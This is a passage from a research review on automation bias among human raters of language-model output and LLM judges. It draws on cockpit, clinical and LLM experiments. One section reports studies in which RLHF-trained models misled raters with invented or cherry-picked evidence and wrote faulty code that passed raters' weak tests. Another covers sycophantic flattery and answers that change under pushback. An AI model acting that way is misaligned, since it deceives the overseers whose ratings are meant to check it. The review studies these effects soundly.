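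Experienced readers of mammograms make omission errors too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which 10 readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without an AI's prompts. Among cancers that the AI failed to mark, the median share that readers detected fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Unlike most of the studies of language-model text, this one compared the same people on the same cases with and without the aid, so it shows an omission effect directly. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong.

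Regular use of an aid may also weaken the skills people need to check it. The same review describes 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose hospitals introduced an AI that marks possible growths during colonoscopy. When they worked without the AI, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. The hospitals were not randomised, so differences in patients or season may account for some of the fall. If the loss of skill is real, a project that shows its raters an LLM judge's verdicts every day should occasionally have them rate without one. This would test whether they still catch errors alone and give them some practice.

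### Teaching people about the two errors

A lesson about automation bias might protect people even if experience doesn't reliably do so. Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. They did the same simulated flight task as in the comparison of people with and without an aid, and the aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives.

A third of the crews were told only that they could check the aid's directives against the instruments, and another third were told only that they must check them. The rest were also told to check every directive, but their training explained that people tend to rely too much on such aids, and described omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every directive.

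| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Told that they could check | 3.84 |
| Told that they must check | 3.31 |
| Told that they must check, and taught about the two errors | 2.59 |

The crews who learned about the errors followed significantly fewer wrong directives than either other group, though they still followed 43% of them. The order to check had no significant effect by itself, and neither did the prompt. Only 32 crews received each kind of training, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the order. But a prompt that appears with every directive, right or wrong, doesn't help people decide which ones to check, and they may soon stop reading it.

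None of this reduced omission errors. Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, whatever their training. The lesson had told students to watch the instruments even when the aid gave no message. Following that advice takes constant effort, whereas a directive gives people a particular moment to recall what they learned. The "Verify" prompt could hardly have helped, because it appeared only when the aid gave a message.

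A similar lesson for assisted raters might therefore make them question an LLM judge's verdict without making them search for faults it failed to flag. For catching such faults, a fixed routine seems more promising, such as comparing the allergies in every summary with the record before opening the judge's report. Raters would then make this check whether or not the judge had flagged a fault.

Skitka measured only the two kinds of error, so it is also unclear whether students who had the lesson began to ignore correct directives. In a rating project, the same behavior would lead to more false rejections.

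### What a second person adds

Airliners have two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. In Skitka's pairs, one student steered and pressed all the buttons. The other helped to watch for events while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Earlier research suggested that pairs could do better or worse than individuals. People often do familiar tasks better in company, but they also tend to make less effort when others share the responsibility, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors as individuals at spotting brief flashes on a screen.

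*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the journal version of the experiment, reports that pairs of students were as likely as students working alone to miss events the automation didn't announce and to follow its wrong directives. Professional pilots in two-person crews also made both kinds of error in a companion study, though that study had no solo pilots for comparison.

If one person misses 31% of unannounced events, the average in this experiment, two people checking independently would both miss only about 10%, or 0.6 of the six events instead of 1.85. A difference that large would probably have shown up with 48 crews of each kind. The second student therefore contributed far less than an independent check. Doing the arithmetic may have taken too much attention, or each student may have left the watching to the other. They also shared one aid, so its failure to announce an event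 could mislead both at once.

Raters on a panel usually work separately, which removes some of these problems. They don't have to persuade a colleague to press a button, and they may not know who else is judging the same output. But they still share an aid if they all see the same verdict from an LLM judge.

Suppose a judge wrongly passes a faulty summary. Raters catch the fault 60% of the time if they haven't seen the judge's verdict and 30% of the time if they have. The project sends a summary for expert review if any of three raters rejects it. Three raters without the verdict would catch 94% of such faults. Three raters with the verdict would catch 66% if they missed faults independently, but only 30% if the verdict led all of them to skip the same passage. Hiding the verdict from just one of the three would raise the 66% to 80% and the 30% to 72%. These rates are invented, but the gain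 from keeping one rater uninformed is greatest when the others are most likely to fail together. It would also lead to more false rejections, since any one rater can send a good summary for review.

### Physicians trained to use language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received unaltered recommendations. The other half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted serious errors for three of the six cases.

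Three reviewers, who did not know which group each physician was in, scored the physicians' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians named the right diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Only half of the flawed group's recommendations contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the other cases, the errors probably lowered reasoning scores by about twice the average difference, or 28 points, on the cases where they appeared. Physicians could choose whether to consult the model, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% in each group did.

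The trial shows that wrong advice still misled physicians after 20 hours of training. It doesn't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it. If the same errors would have lowered untrained physicians' performance by 25 points, the training prevented nearly half of the drop. If they would have lowered it by 14 points, the training prevented none of the drop, and if by 8, the training made the drop larger, perhaps by giving physicians more confidence in the model.

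To tell them apart, researchers would need to randomly assign physicians to take the training or not, then give half of each group flawed advice and the other half good advice. The effect of training on the bias would be the difference between the two groups in how much flawed advice lowered performance. Comparing only the physicians who received flawed advice would not be enough, since training might also improve the use of good advice. Adding a group with no AI would show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than with none.

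A later trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether cues about the advice's accuracy help physicians who have already had AI training. The 72 physicians judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice again contained three planted errors. Half of the physicians were also shown ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each case, this group also saw a percentage and a traffic light showing how accurate the recommendation was likely to be, based on ratings from three other language models. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

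Unlike Skitka's "Verify" prompt, the traffic light differed from case to case, so it could direct physicians to the advice that most needed checking. But the light is itself an automated aid. A physician who rejects a recommendation because the light is red may be deferring to three models instead of one, and would have no protection when those models made the same mistake as ChatGPT. The trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the benchmark figure, because the same physicians saw both.

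### Believers and sceptics

In Skitka's comparison of students with and without an aid, those who believed the aid made them more accurate made more omission errors (r = 0.44) and more commission errors (r = 0.59). Those who thought a larger share of its directives were wrong made fewer of both (r = −0.35 and −0.44). Skitka summarizes the last result in reverse, as if the students who trusted the aid most made the fewest errors, but the variable is labelled as the share of bad directives. The students gave these answers after the flights, so the errors they caught may have shaped their opinions of the aid as much as their opinions affected which errors they caught.

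Opinions about a particular aid also differ from a general belief in computers. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in a study of accountability by Skitka's group, students who believed that computers make better decisions than people were only slightly more prone to commission errors. In the group's earlier work, that belief strongly predicted whether people followed a computer against contrary information. The group's explanation was that all the information in the earlier work was easy to see, so people mainly had to decide which source to believe. When evidence takes effort to find, whether people look for it matters more than what they think of computers.

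Distrust of AI specifically may matter little if people defer to any confident adviser. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was credited to an AI or to a human expert. A rater who distrusts machines but respects experts might resist a verdict labelled "AI" and accept the same verdict from a senior colleague who had copied it from an AI.

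Beck and colleagues' experiment with emissions tables is the best evidence on attitudes among people who rate an AI's output directly. Participants who were more sceptical of AI caught more of its errors but also rejected more of its correct values. The table and the rules were on the same screen as the AI's value, so the experiment resembles the early work in which beliefs mattered most. Attitudes might matter less when raters have to search for evidence.

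Since the sceptics rejected more of both the correct and incorrect values, much of their advantage in catching errors could come from a lower threshold for rejecting values rather than better judgement. The experiment also favoured them, because four of the seven scored values were wrong. For example, a sceptic who catches 70% of errors and rejects 30% of right answers has almost the same sensitivity (1.05) as an enthusiast who catches 60% and rejects 20% (1.09). On Beck and colleagues' mix of values, the sceptic would judge 70% of values correctly and the enthusiast 69%. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the sceptic would still judge 70% correctly, but the enthusiast would reach 79%.

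People can also fail to use good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the physicians gained so little, but its researchers proposed, among other explanations, that they dismissed correct suggestions. Physicians who do this miss a chance to improve their diagnoses, but some excess suspicion may be worth accepting in raters hired to find a model's errors. The project would need to include enough correct outputs to measure how often raters wrongly reject them.

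## Where fluent, open-ended text breaks the comparison

Anyone who applies the cockpit and clinic findings to raters is relying on an analogy. Accountability or workload should affect raters as it affected pilots, provided that the two situations are alike in the ways that matter. The analogy has at least five premises:

1. The aid is separate from the thing judged.
2. A trustworthy, independent instrument can show when the aid is wrong.
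3. The aid's advice is a discrete claim that is either right or wrong.
4. The aid does not argue its case.
5. Nobody optimised the aid to win the approval of the person who judges it.

All five conditions held in Skitka's flight task. Each event had either happened or not, and students could check whether it had on accurate instruments. The aid gave no reasons, and nobody had tuned it to please the students.

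When a premise behind an old finding fails, researchers may still be able to measure the same effect by changing the comparison or expecting a different size. In other cases the finding has no meaning for the new task, because nothing in that task corresponds to what the old experiment measured.

### Taking the aid away

The central finding of the older research is that people miss more problems with a faulty aid than with no aid. This finding has no equivalent when people rate a model's output directly, because the output is the aid, and without it there would be nothing to judge.

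The comparison partly holds because some parts of an output support others. A model's answer to a legal question may come with an explanation, a list of cases and a remark that the law is settled. An experimenter can remove any of these and keep the answer, treating the explanation, for example, as the aid. This measures how the explanation affects people's judgement, but not how far they defer to the answer itself.

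In assisted rating, the old comparison still works because the LLM judge is a separate program, although it isn't necessarily independent. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama each labelled the same 200 quotations from community conversations. The two models' labels matched each other more closely than either model's matched the labels that a majority of unaided people chose. Measured against the majority labels, GPT-4 had an average F1 score of 0.47 and Llama 0.44, while Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels.

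This would matter most if a judge shared the mistakes of the model it checks. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 outputs wrong, and a judge flags 80 of them and none of the correct ones. An unflagged output then has about a 2% chance of being wrong. If the judge instead repeats half of the model's errors and flags 80% of the other half, it misses 60, and the chance rises to about 6%. A developer who had measured the judge on another model's outputs would not know this. Cockpit instruments can also fail together, for example if they share a power supply, but an engineer can look for that in a wiring diagram.

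The old findings apply to assisted rating if the judge's reliability is measured on the model it will check. Comparing ratings with and without the aid isn't meaningful for direct rating.

### When the answer key is wrong

A rater's reference answer is less reliable than the gauges in Skitka's study, and the better the model, the more often the reference answer is wrong when it disagrees with the model's output.

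*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using web search and other tools, solved 49. The researchers at first thought it had failed several more. When they rechecked these cases with the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. The corrected solutions all agreed with the model's.

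A rater who had accepted those answers from the start would have counted as over-reliant under the original solutions, even though the corrected solutions show that the rater was right. A colleague who had rejected the answers for contradicting an expert would have been wrong. A commission error means following wrong advice despite contrary evidence, so the term applies only if that evidence is sound.

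*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists reviewed 308 apparent model errors from six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They traced 194 to faulty questions or reference solutions and 95 to graders that had rejected right answers. Only 19 were real mistakes by the model. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as *P*/(3√6) and the automatic grader gave no credit, although this equals the reference solution, √6*P*/18. Another question left out a convention that changes the answer by a factor of four.

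These shares don't describe the benchmarks as a whole. For four of the six, the physicists reviewed only questions on which the original grading had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and faulty questions will be concentrated among those questions. On those four benchmarks, they also didn't look for wrong answers that had passed because they matched a wrong reference.

Errors in the answer key distort catch rates more as models improve. Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the key is wrong on 30 others. A perfect rater who rejects exactly those 200 answers will appear to have caught 200 of 230 errors, or 87%. If a better model gets only 20 wrong and the key has the same 30 errors, the same rater will appear to have caught 20 of 50, or 40%. Anyone comparing the two rates might conclude that the more reliable model had made the rater complacent.

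Correcting the answer key can introduce the same bias, because an expert who rereads a solution after seeing the model's answer is doing assisted rating. The model's answer gave the physicists a reason to check the solution, and they could do that by redoing the calculation instead of trusting the model. Where the reference answer is a considered opinion, an expert who changes it after reading a fluent argument may be correcting a mistake or deferring to the model. A second expert who hasn't seen the model's answer would help to tell which.

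This problem affects direct and assisted rating equally, because in both the rater needs something to check against. Where a record exists, the findings from aviation and clinical decision support need only modest adjustment. For example, if an experimenter changes a warfarin dose from 3 mg to 5 mg, the new figure is wrong however capable the model is. But when the model is more accurate than any available reference, the catch rate is meaningless until someone establishes which answers are wrong.

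### Labels with no right answer

A rater who judges whether a speaker sounds mistrustful can't check the answer against a reference, unlike a clinician who can look up a dose. The annotators in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* had this kind of task. In the main part of the study, they read excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York and chose from 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some annotators saw a model's suggestions as text, some saw the same text with a note that it came from AI, and some saw the suggested labels already highlighted on the form.

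The suggestions changed the 410 annotators' labels without saving them time. In the New York task, people who saw suggestions took between 66 and 91 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 for those who didn't, though they spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. The overlap between the majority's choices and GPT-4's rose from 40% to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared. GPT-4's average F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the researchers graded it against the assisted labels. The largest rise was on "health education and support", from 0.20 to 0.76. GPT-4's labels were the same in both calculations, so the scores rose only because the annotators' labels had changed.

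The study doesn't support counting every adopted suggestion as a commission error, because the majority judgment of unaided annotators isn't a reliable measure of the truth. Annotators working alone showed only low to medium agreement with each other, so a model that departs from their majority may be no further from the truth than another five people would be.

People may also have adopted labels for good reasons. The label "basing decisions on data" received a majority on 4 excerpts among unaided annotators and on 19 among those who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text. With 20 labels to keep in mind, unaided annotators could easily have overlooked some that fitted, and a suggestion would have reminded them. But assisted annotators could also have accepted a label that was merely plausible, and the counts are consistent with both explanations.

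Third, the model may have used a different concept. GPT-4 might count any useful advice from a community group as health education, while most people might reserve the term for organised teaching. An annotator who adopts the broader meaning has changed the definition rather than misread the excerpt.

The machine's authority also may not have contributed much to the effect. Annotators found the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not the form labeled them as AI-generated. This is consistent with anchoring on any reasonable starting point, although people who weren't told the source may have guessed it.

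Researchers can still measure dependence without deciding who is right. If two groups label the same excerpts with suggestions from different models, and each group's labels end up closer to those of the model it saw, the suggestions must have caused the difference. Another group in this study saw Llama's suggestions, and Llama's average score also rose to 0.79. Comparing the two assisted groups' labels directly would complete the test.

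Dependence on assistance can do harm even when nobody has made an identifiable mistake. Of the three personal motives for vaccination that annotators could choose, reliance on data was the least common in the unaided labels and tied for second in the assisted ones. A health department would draw different conclusions from the two sets about what persuades people to get vaccinated.

Some projects have rules for grading such judgements. Jain and colleagues told their fact-checkers to mark an opinion as accurate if it was reasonable and widely held, and gave them a separate label for disputed claims. Raters then have to judge how widely held an opinion is, and it may seem more common than it is when a model states it confidently.

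Researchers can also get a right-or-wrong score by planting errors. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, had 77 people complete a survival quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip with a chatbot that gave them planted misinformation. They measured how much of the misinformation ended up in the finished work. Heavy reliers tended to skip the task description and paste whole sections, while light reliers read the task closely and edited what they pasted. But the score covers only the planted statements. A trip plan without any of them could still be exhausting, and whether a traveller was wrong to accept it would depend on taste.

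The findings from aviation and clinical decision support therefore apply to the checkable claims within a text, if researchers score those claims one by one. For judgements that people partly define as they make them, "commission error" has no meaning in either direct or assisted rating, and researchers can measure only how far the machine shifted the verdicts.

### An aid that gives reasons

A language model usually adds a paragraph on why its answer is right, which may inform people, persuade them or do both.

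Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* with 308 people, who each answered eight two-choice factual questions. For each question, they saw one response from "Theta", a fictional model that was right half the time. The response could include an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

| What came with Theta's answer | People who agreed when it was right | People who agreed when it was wrong |
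|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers, while sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. If disagreeing counts as rejecting, explanations raised the criterion from 0.61 to 0.86, meaning people needed more evidence before rejecting an answer, but sensitivity didn't fall, going from −0.33 to −0.17. Sources barely changed the criterion, at 0.55, and raised sensitivity to 0.15. Sensitivity was sometimes negative because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more likely than its right ones.

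Sources may have helped partly just by being present, because 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one source ended up with the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but opened none. People chose whether to open sources, so those who did may have been more careful and done better anyway.

The links were also unusually good. Even those that accompanied a wrong answer were real and mostly accurate, so anyone who followed them could find the contradiction. If a model cites a page containing the same mistake, following the link won't reveal it. Outside material can also make people overconfident. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims against retrieved passages were more confident in their wrong judgements than people who saw only a model's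 explanation.

Whether to show explanations depends on what the project needs. In this experiment, adding an explanation to the sources raised accuracy by 6.5 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a better model, explanations would raise overall accuracy once the model was right more than about 57% of the time. A project that hires raters to find errors might still hide the explanations.

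Explanations can also expose a wrong answer. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

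This is weaker evidence than the results for explanations and sources. Kim and colleagues didn't create the inconsistencies, so the three questions may have differed from the other nine in some other way. In a later experiment with the same set-up, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), inconsistency changed several other measures of reliance but not people's accuracy. In the original experiment, about seven in ten people accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted, even though they could see the contrary evidence without opening a source.

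### Sounding right with the answer held fixed

Kim and colleagues' explanations contained arguments as well as confident prose. To isolate the effect of style, an experiment has to change the wording while keeping the answer the same.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues took a model's answer to a question and generated nine explanations for it, in three lengths and with low, medium or high certainty in the opening words. They had 179 of their 301 participants estimate the chance that the answer was right. More certain wording and longer explanations both raised the estimates, although the extra length made the answers no more accurate.

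The wording could also help. Language models have internal probabilities for their answers that users don't normally see. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to these probabilities, hesitant when they were low and certain when they were high, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Confident prose misleads when every answer is worded with equal confidence. Raters have little reason to rely on tone that carries no information, but these participants evidently responded to it anyway.

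In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had earlier used hidden instructions to make models write either assertively or cautiously, and crowdworkers then marked the errors. Judged against the researchers' own careful marking of a sample, the crowdworkers overlooked more factual errors in assertive text than in cautious text. This comparison is less controlled than Steyvers and colleagues', because the instructions also changed the content. Cautious responses were shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong, and 24% of them were refusals, compared with 3.5% normally. Complex vocabulary had no significant effect on how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

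More text can also make people more confident in their mistakes. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), average confidence in wrong judgements rose from 3.46 without model-written explanations to 3.90 with the fullest ones. However, the fullest explanations were also the only ones with which more confident people tended to be more accurate, though very slightly. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), with 1,364 participants, also found that people became more confident after seeing a model's answers, especially when the answers were shown with the model's stated confidence.

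The older findings still mean something, but they are harder to interpret here because an assisted rater who follows a wrong critique may have been persuaded by its argument rather than deferring to it. To separate persuasion from deference, experimenters need groups that see the verdict alone, the reasons alone, and both. The usual remedy is to show people evidence, but that evidence shouldn't come from the explanation it is supposed to test.

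In direct rating, the explanation is part of what raters judge, and a good one deserves credit. Raters make a mistake when they rely on the explanation instead of checking the answer.

### Models trained on raters' approval

Developers adjust language models towards outputs that raters approve of, whereas gauges aren't adjusted to show the readings pilots like. The outputs being rated therefore partly reflect the raters' own habits.

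Hosking and colleagues found that raters' overall quality scores correlated strongly with how assertive a response seemed (r = 0.68). Llama 2, which was heavily trained on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. They called these findings preliminary because good answers may sound more assertive anyway, and the models differed in other ways.

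Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten to judge a computer program. After the models were trained, the share of outputs that raters approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. On story questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that raters caught fell from 59% to 35% with one training signal and from 53% to 30% with another.

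The trained models supported wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. In a pilot of the programming task, the researchers had noticed that raters wrote only two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write faulty programs that passed the raters' tests and were harder to read.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) disputed that this was ordinary training. They found that the code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, wasn't given the stories. Under those conditions, a model can't learn to answer correctly and can raise its score only by making its answers sound correct. When they repeated one of the two story settings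 with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose along with the reward during training, from 49% to 72%.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one setting and didn't repeat the part with human raters. In the original experiment, those raters accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. The critique undermines the inference that standard training would have the same effect. The experiment still supports a narrower conclusion, that rewarding approval favours persuasion when the rater or reward model can't see the evidence. Raters who never open the source are in much the same position as a reward model that isn't given the story.

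Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that products have already misled users as a result. They attribute those cases to training on feedback from users, who may enjoy being agreed with, rather than from hired raters, whose job is to check. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes a well-known example, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered people excessively. But it also cites an analysis of preference data in which human evaluators tended to favour responses that matched a user's beliefs, so hired raters can also reward agreement.

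Training a model on raters' approval can lower the share of errors they catch, even if no answer becomes more persuasive. Suppose a model makes 100 obvious errors, of which raters catch 80%, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 20%, so they catch half overall. If training removes errors in proportion to how often raters caught them, 20 obvious errors and 80 subtle ones remain, and raters catch 32% of those. The rate falls even though raters read as carefully as before and the model makes half as many errors. This effect can't explain the drop that Wen and colleagues measured, because they compared the same questions before and after training, but it could explain a similar drop between two versions of a commercial model.

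Questioning the model is an obvious way to check its answer, but the training may make this less reliable than a pilot's second look at a working gauge. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models learn to treat a request to reconsider as a sign that their first answer was wrong, and may change it even when the person is mistaken. If a rater asks "are you sure?" and the answer changes, the rater has learned little about which answer was right. An unchanged answer isn't proof of correctness either. Some of Liu and colleagues' participants doubted a planted falsehood, asked the chatbot about it and then accepted it.

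To apply the aviation and clinical findings to direct rating, researchers need to compare catch rates only on a fixed set of errors that training hasn't already filtered. Once developers have trained a model to obtain approval, approval is no longer a meaningful measure of quality. The same caution applies to assisted rating if the LLM judge's critiques also come from a model trained to write what people like to read.

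### Differences of degree

One defence of the comparison is that older aids already had these features to a lesser extent. Cockpit warnings also persuade, through red lights, sounds and urgent wording, and nearly all the pilots who saw a false engine-fire message shut the engine down. The correct clinical answer is often uncertain, and pathologists' estimates of the same tissue image differ from one occasion to the next. Manufacturers also redesign alarms that their customers dislike. Ibrahim and colleagues connect over-reliance on language models to research on automation going back to the 1990s, although they note that most of that research concerned tasks with clear standards.

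The reply is right about persuasion. A warning light and a three-paragraph critique both push people towards a verdict, and an experiment can measure how strongly. The reply is also largely right about training for approval. The practical question there is how far a particular model's errors have become the kinds its raters tend to miss.

Reference answers differ from instruments that almost never fail only in how often they are wrong, but that difference can reverse a result. If an answer key is wrong on 3% of questions, its errors hardly matter when the model is wrong on 20%. When the model is wrong on 2%, scoring raters against the same key can put a careless rater who follows the key above a careful one who doesn't. Experience with instruments that almost never fail gives no guidance on that case.

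The reply fails for direct rating and for labels with no right answer. The comparison is possible only if an experimenter can remove the aid and still leave something to judge, which direct rating doesn't allow. As for labels, a biopsy or the patient's later health may settle a disputed diagnosis, but no later event will settle whether an excerpt was really about "health education and support".

A single rating form can include some questions that have a correct answer and others that don't. For example, a nurse reviewing a discharge summary may have to confirm the warfarin dose and then score how considerate the summary sounds. If a model has already suggested answers to both, the nurse can accept a wrong dose, which is the kind of error studied in aviation and clinical decision support. For tone, researchers can find out whether the suggestion changed the nurse's score, but not whether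 the nurse was wrong to change it.
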